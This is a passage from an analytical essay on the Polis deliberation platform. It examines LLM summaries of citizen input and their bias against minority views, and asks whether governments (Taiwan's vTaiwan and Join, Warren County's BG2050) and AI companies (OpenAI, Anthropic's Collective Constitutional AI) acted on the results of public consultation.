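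Openness is a stronger point in their favour. CompDem publishes the platform's code and its analysis notebooks, and conveners can publish the votes. Gelauff needed these to find the routing formula, date the bug and recount the groups. The exports don't show when conveners moderated each statement or when the software recalculated the groups. Adding those records would allow a fuller audit. In the meantime, Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting ends, which takes skills that most town councils don't have.

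### Summaries written by AI

Even with the automatic report, a successful conversation takes dozens of hours of expert analysis, according to the 2023 paper. The paper tested whether an LLM could do some of that work, using Anthropic's Claude mainly on a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, to which about 2,000 residents had contributed.

The early summaries were poor. The model could read only part of the conversation at a time, so the researchers merged summaries of separate batches. In one summary, a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which doesn't tell the reader what the group wanted. A newer version could take in all the statements along with each group's votes, and it identified specific disputes, such as a fairness ordinance that one group supported and the other opposed. The researchers found that the summaries agreed with their own analysis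 of the data, but they had no independent raters.

They also asked Claude to write new statements that everyone might support. One read, in part, "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Nobody voted on it, and the authors acknowledge that only participants could have shown whether it was a point of consensus. Connor calls such results "illusions of consensus", because generic wording can make people appear to agree while the conflict remains. The example supports her, since hardly anyone in Bowling Green would vote against a thriving community, and the statement would not help the town decide about the ordinance.

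Two further experiments bear on minority views. In one, a language model without the extra training that makes it an assistant predicted how individual participants would vote. Its confidence closely matched how often they agreed, but the authors warned that people with unusual combinations of opinions might be systematically misrepresented. In the other, Claude itself voted on the statements, and its votes were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive group, so a summary by Claude could lean the same way.

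The paper identifies the main risks: a model may invent details, reflect political bias or leave out part of the range of opinion. It also says that replacing groups of people with simulations would be "catastrophic" for deliberation. It calls for humans to check every summary and for participants to review the description of their own group. A model could cite the statements behind each claim and score how well a draft covered each statement, so that an editor could see which ones the draft had neglected.

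Later evidence supports the worry about omissions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten questions. Five models summarised these opinions, and 4,500 other people wrote their own opinions and rated how well the summaries represented their views. The researchers used those ratings to train an automatic judge, which then scored summaries from 18 models from 0 to 1.

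To test minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Those who said yes scored lower for every model. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs, or roughly 0.6 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale, and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. Opinions with unusual content also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the result.

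The automatic judge is imperfect, and its ratings have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier and were given only free text, whereas a model summarising a Polis conversation can also be given each group's votes, which may help it represent minority views. Even so, the gap appeared under two very different definitions of a minority, which makes it hard to dismiss. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the experiment in calling for methods that avoid "false consensus". It also cites the experiment as evidence that the order of contributions affects summaries, although the researchers found no meaningful effect.

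Some alternatives to Polis's existing summaries do not use AI. In a 2024 randomised trial that Gelauff describes, Venkat tested summaries from three methods on a nationally representative sample. One came from Polis, one from computational social choice, which studies algorithms for combining people's preferences, and one from a formal model of how arguments conflict. People felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by the Polis one. Megill and CompDem do not appear to have responded to the trial.

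CompDem's current practice is harder to establish. CompDem still says in its FAQ that Polis uses no natural language processing. But *Polis 2.0*, an undated set of slides by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, describes a conversation on AI with over 1,000 Americans recruited to match population quotas. The convener supplied about 150 seed statements. Participants contributed about 1,000 statements, and human moderators removed 300 others. The software found two groups, of 773 and 273 people.

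The slides include part of a "consensus statement" on jobs but do not explain who or what wrote it. Numbers follow its claims and appear to refer to participants' statements, as the 2023 paper had proposed. This is an improvement because a reader with the data could look up each statement. But the excerpt gives no vote counts, and the slides describe human moderation of participants' statements without mentioning any human check of the summary.

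Even with citations, readers can't tell how many participants agree with a whole summary. The excerpt joins six numbered claims into one text that begins "We agree". Suppose 80 per cent of participants agreed with each claim. If their answers were independent, only $0.8^6$, or about 26 per cent, would agree with all six. If the dissenters on each claim were mostly different people, perhaps nobody would. CompDem could ask participants to vote on the finished text, much as Megill and his co-authors proposed in 2023, and publish each group's answer beside it.

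## Whether anyone acts on the results

Critics object that a Polis conversation lets a convener gain legitimacy while remaining free to ignore what people said. For example, even if the summary is accurate and both of the town's opinion groups want the market square closed on Saturdays, the council can keep the car park. It can also close the square, as it had always planned to, and credit the residents. Either way, it can say that it consulted the town.

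Polis cannot make conveners act on the results, so the test is to compare what they promised with what they did. Taiwan has one of the longest records to examine.

### Uber in Taiwan

After student-led protests in 2014, Taiwan's government invited activists to build a platform for consulting the public, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Volunteers from the civic technology community g0v built vTaiwan the following year. In the summer of 2015, as Shareable recounts, they ran a four-week Polis conversation about UberX, the Uber service in which drivers carry passengers in their own cars.

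On the page for vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* conversation, the organisers promised only to ask the transport ministry to respond and then decide whether to open another stage of discussion. They also said the system was meant to find distinct groups and their shared opinions, not to count people.

On 27 August 2015, officials from three ministries met with Uber, taxi companies and academics while nearly 200 people watched online. The transcript, *UberX consultation* (2015), shows that they were far from a decision. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became digital minister, presented six widely supported recommendations and warned that some of them conflicted. A government legal official said the opinions would serve as "a reference" for future policy, and the moderator called the exercise "stage zero opinion collection".

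Agreement that regulation should be fair did not settle what the regulation should be. The transport ministry argued that Uber was running a taxi business, because it set the prices and dispatched the drivers, and that Taiwan already had rules for such businesses. Uber's representatives pointed to votes for new rules in both opinion groups.

The meeting also let participants question Uber directly, which they could not do by voting. Uber had advertised insurance cover of NT$20 million, and participants demanded to know which company provided it. Uber's representatives had not brought the policy, but said that the minister's office would receive it for review.

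Tang later said that the parties were "bound to the words they said" at the meeting, and that the government ratified the result in August 2016. But the matter still looked unsettled. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that month that taxi operators would support the government's plan for a more flexible kind of taxi only if it asked Uber to withdraw its investment. In late October, according to Fortune (2016), the cabinet announced agreement on raising the maximum fine from T$150,000 to T$25 million.

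Wu, Chen and Kuo (2017) reported in *Government holds firm in talks with Uber* that the transport minister was still refusing in January 2017 to let Uber match passengers with private cars. He insisted that Uber pay local taxes, carry insurance and accept supervision. Once the tougher law took effect, Uber faced fines of up to NT$45.1 million and wrote to the ministry offering to work with taxi firms, according to PTS's *Uber extends olive branch to motc, taxis*.

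vTaiwan drew its legitimacy from every domestic party showing up and agreeing, and Tang said this process did not work for Uber. On another occasion, Tang said that UberX had not yet met the shared demands on tax, registration and insurance.

Uber restarted legally by working with rental-car companies. Two years later the ministry proposed new rental rules, and Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the consultation had excluded drivers, rental firms, customers and platforms. Uber had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the government had stopped consulting some of the people whom vTaiwan had included. Uber now operates as a registered taxi fleet. Tang says the law also lets taxis drop the yellow paint and charge more at busy times, and lets villagers form transport co-operatives.

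MIT Technology Review described the outcome as regulation along the lines that vTaiwan had produced. That description is fair on tax, insurance and equal treatment, but it leaves out the fines and the refusal to allow private cars. It also doesn't show that the conversation caused the rules. The ministry would probably have demanded tax and insurance anyway, since other governments did, and its officials said at the 2015 meeting that they were already discussing higher-grade taxis. The conversation may have made the reform easier to pass, but the published record isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the fines or the ministry's existing plans.

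### What counts as government action

vTaiwan's website claimed in August 2018 that 80 per cent of its 26 cases had led to "decisive government action". That would be about 21 cases, but the phrase could cover a new law or a draft that went nowhere.

Officials, merchants and groups worried about children buying alcohol had been arguing for about four years over the rules for online alcohol sales. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they had agreed to limit sales to a few platforms, require credit cards and have buyers collect their purchases from convenience stores. Megill told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately". The government put the suggestions into a draft bill.

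He was describing the agreement, which did not become law. A new administration took office that year and withdrew every pending bill, including this one. The magazine does not report whether vTaiwan counted the case as a success. Another case did lead to a law, which lets financial technology firms run small experiments outside the usual rules.

The government also chose the subjects. It used vTaiwan only for questions about the digital economy, reasoning that people who cared about those would be comfortable online. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, thought it should have tried pensions and labour reform. A government that consults people only where it has little to lose can follow their advice quite often without giving up much power, so even if the 80 per cent figure is accurate, it could overstate the influence of the process.

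By 2018 vTaiwan was struggling. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said it had come "close to death" at times. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create it, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore it. Kao warned that consultations without consequences could turn into "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* attributes the later decline to the pandemic, which stopped face-to-face meetings, and to the burden on volunteers, the narrow range of subjects and the government's lack of any duty to respond.

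Join, Taiwan's government-run petition platform, also uses Polis and had a firmer rule. Agencies that had agreed to take part had to answer any petition with more than 5,000 signatures point by point and explain what they accepted or rejected, though they could still say no. Nearly five million people were on Join by 2018, while about 200,000 had ever taken part in a vTaiwan discussion. The rule may explain some of that difference, but running Join from inside government probably helped too.

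### Public input at AI companies

In May 2023 Megill met with seven OpenAI staff in San Francisco. According to Perrigo, one of them, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wanted Megill's help. OpenAI gave $1 million in grants that year for research on "democratic inputs" to AI. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Perrigo that AI had made "mass-scale direct democracy" possible because it "can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". Early in 2024 OpenAI announced a team to apply the research to its products.

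In its call for proposals, OpenAI asked, for example, when an AI system should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group would "ultimately decide on an outcome", but said that the first experiments were not "(at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions". It was paying for designs of a process whose decisions it had not agreed to follow. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it can't show that the public has any control over the company.

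Henry Farrell, a political scientist, quotes the call at length in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. He argues that the call gave the public the questions that AI companies find troublesome and unprofitable, and left out those central to the business, such as who decides when to release a model and who gets the money. He writes in *There's a model for democratizing AI* that such an exercise provides "a thin patina of legitimacy".

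Farrell takes his deeper objection from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. A panel that resembles the public can tell a company what the public thinks, but the public didn't authorise the panel to act for it and can't hold it to account. The company can then ignore an answer it doesn't like. Farrell doesn't think the people who run these projects are cynics, and says many of them fight hard for resources inside their organisations.

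His argument is convincing about OpenAI's call, which did leave out releases and profits. It also complicates any attempt to fix the problem by making the results binding. If nobody authorised the panel, forcing a company to obey it would limit the company's power without giving that power to the public. Voters would have more control over a law, or over a regulator that answers to an elected government.

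A simpler version of the objection is that asking people for input without giving them authority is market research, not democracy. Anthropic's experiment with Polis, Collective Constitutional AI, is a good test of this objection because the company trained a model on the answers. Anthropic ran the project in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 US adults submitted 1,127 statements on how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

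Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a set of written principles. In the method it used then, a model compared two possible answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and those choices shaped its later behaviour. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with enough support across the opinion groups, and rewrote them in a form the model could use to choose between answers. This took judgement, because a statement such as "AI should be controlled and have limits" gives a model very little help in choosing.

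Anthropic then trained two models, one on the public's principles and one on its own. Both were the size of Claude Instant, its smaller commercial model at the time. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. Their political leanings were similar, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories.

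Anthropic, not the public, decided which part of training the principles would affect and whether any product would use them. In 2024 it reported adding one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. This gave the public more influence on a product than market research usually does, though only through one sentence that Anthropic chose.

OpenAI has since gone somewhat further, without Polis. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed parts of the document in response and rejected some suggestions. People outside the company could see what had changed, though OpenAI still made the final decisions.

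A month earlier, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit had advised OpenAI's board on the direction of the nonprofit that oversees the company. In *The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission Report* (2025), the commission said it had heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations in three months. It asked how AI could benefit local communities, which comes closer to Farrell's question about money. Its advice did not bind the board either.

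### Bowling Green

A county government has less freedom than a company to ignore the people it consults, since residents can vote it out. Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. In February and March 2025, it asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see over the next 25 years. The BG 2050 initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) confirms that the conversation ran on Polis.

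According to the project's own report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, about 131 each, and contributed 3,940 ideas. Doug Gorman, the county's elected chief executive, told County News in *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* that the county's in-person meetings usually draw fewer than 200 people. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* compares the turnout to one in ten residents of Bowling Green, but the conversation covered the whole county, and the turnout was about one in 20 of the county's population.

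Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, processed the results with an AI tool called Sensemaker. The tool sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and produced a public report in minutes, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas*. More than half of the ideas won agreement from at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. Popular ideas included bringing more specialist doctors to the area, protecting historic buildings and using empty commercial space before building more.

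When the report came out, MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) said the real test was whether the government would act. Eight volunteer groups, covering subjects such as housing and public health, then read the results alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations. A local consultancy, InnoEngine, condensed these into nine priorities, which the initiative presented to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026.

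Some of the public's favourites are recognisable in the plan's nine priorities, including better access to healthcare, the preservation of historic areas and a developed riverfront. But the first priority, "Telling the Bowling Green Area Story with 'Oneness'", sounds more like the work of a committee. The summaries of the priorities include no vote figures, so a resident can't tell from them which priorities came from the 7,890 participants and which from about 100 community leaders.

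Gorman most often cites the riverfront as his example. He told Bowling Green Daily News that redevelopment drew "over 80% positive feedback" in *What Could BG Be?*, and the county later asked the federal government for money. But the county had held numerous planning sessions about the riverfront before the conversation, so the vote strengthened an existing plan. An outdoor music venue is better evidence of influence, since County News reports that the county began exploring an amphitheatre on the site because of the feedback.

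The results may have their largest effect on Warren County's next comprehensive plan. Planning staff have re-sorted the million votes to fit the plan's categories, with particular attention to land use, according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). They scheduled more meetings and surveys for the rest of 2026 and expect to finish the plan by the end of 2027. Land use will be a harder test of whether the county acts on the results than the vision document, because a decision about where to build usually leaves some people worse off.

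Enthusiasm has outpaced results. Google reports that 83 per cent of the residents it surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan, but that figure measures only expectations. WNKY reported in *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project* that officials met in Bowling Green in November 2025 to launch a national version called "We the People", months before the county had its nine priorities. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard programme, suggests that cities should next trace individual government actions back to the feedback behind them. Warren County could do this now by publishing the relevant statements and votes beside each of its nine priorities.

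### What the makers ask of conveners

Liz Barry describes Polis as a step in a process, which implies that a convener should not present the results as a verdict. Her description does not commit the convener to acting on them.

It is harder to find a direct answer from Megill on what a convener should promise before a conversation starts, or on whether the results should bind AI companies. His criticism of democracy concerns a different problem. In Perrigo's article, as in the 2021 paper, he complains that voting loses much of what people think. His co-founder Christopher Small called the difficulty of gathering and combining opinions a "signal problem" in a 2018 talk to programmers that Connor quotes.

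Sometimes missing information is the problem. Megill says that in the alcohol case, each side was willing to give the other most of what it wanted, but neither had known it. But a council that needs the parking fees may already know that residents want the square closed, and a better map of their opinions won't give it a reason to act.

AI companies also face competition, and Perrigo reports that this made it uncertain whether public input would ever bind them. A company that let the public delay a release could lose customers to a rival that had made no such promise, so a voluntary commitment is likely to be weakest on the most important decisions.

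A town council doesn't have that excuse, and it could adopt Join's rule. Before the conversation opens, it could publish the decision at stake, the date of the vote and the name of the councillor responsible. It could also promise a written answer to every statement that both groups support. The council could still keep the car park, but it would have to tell Marta why.
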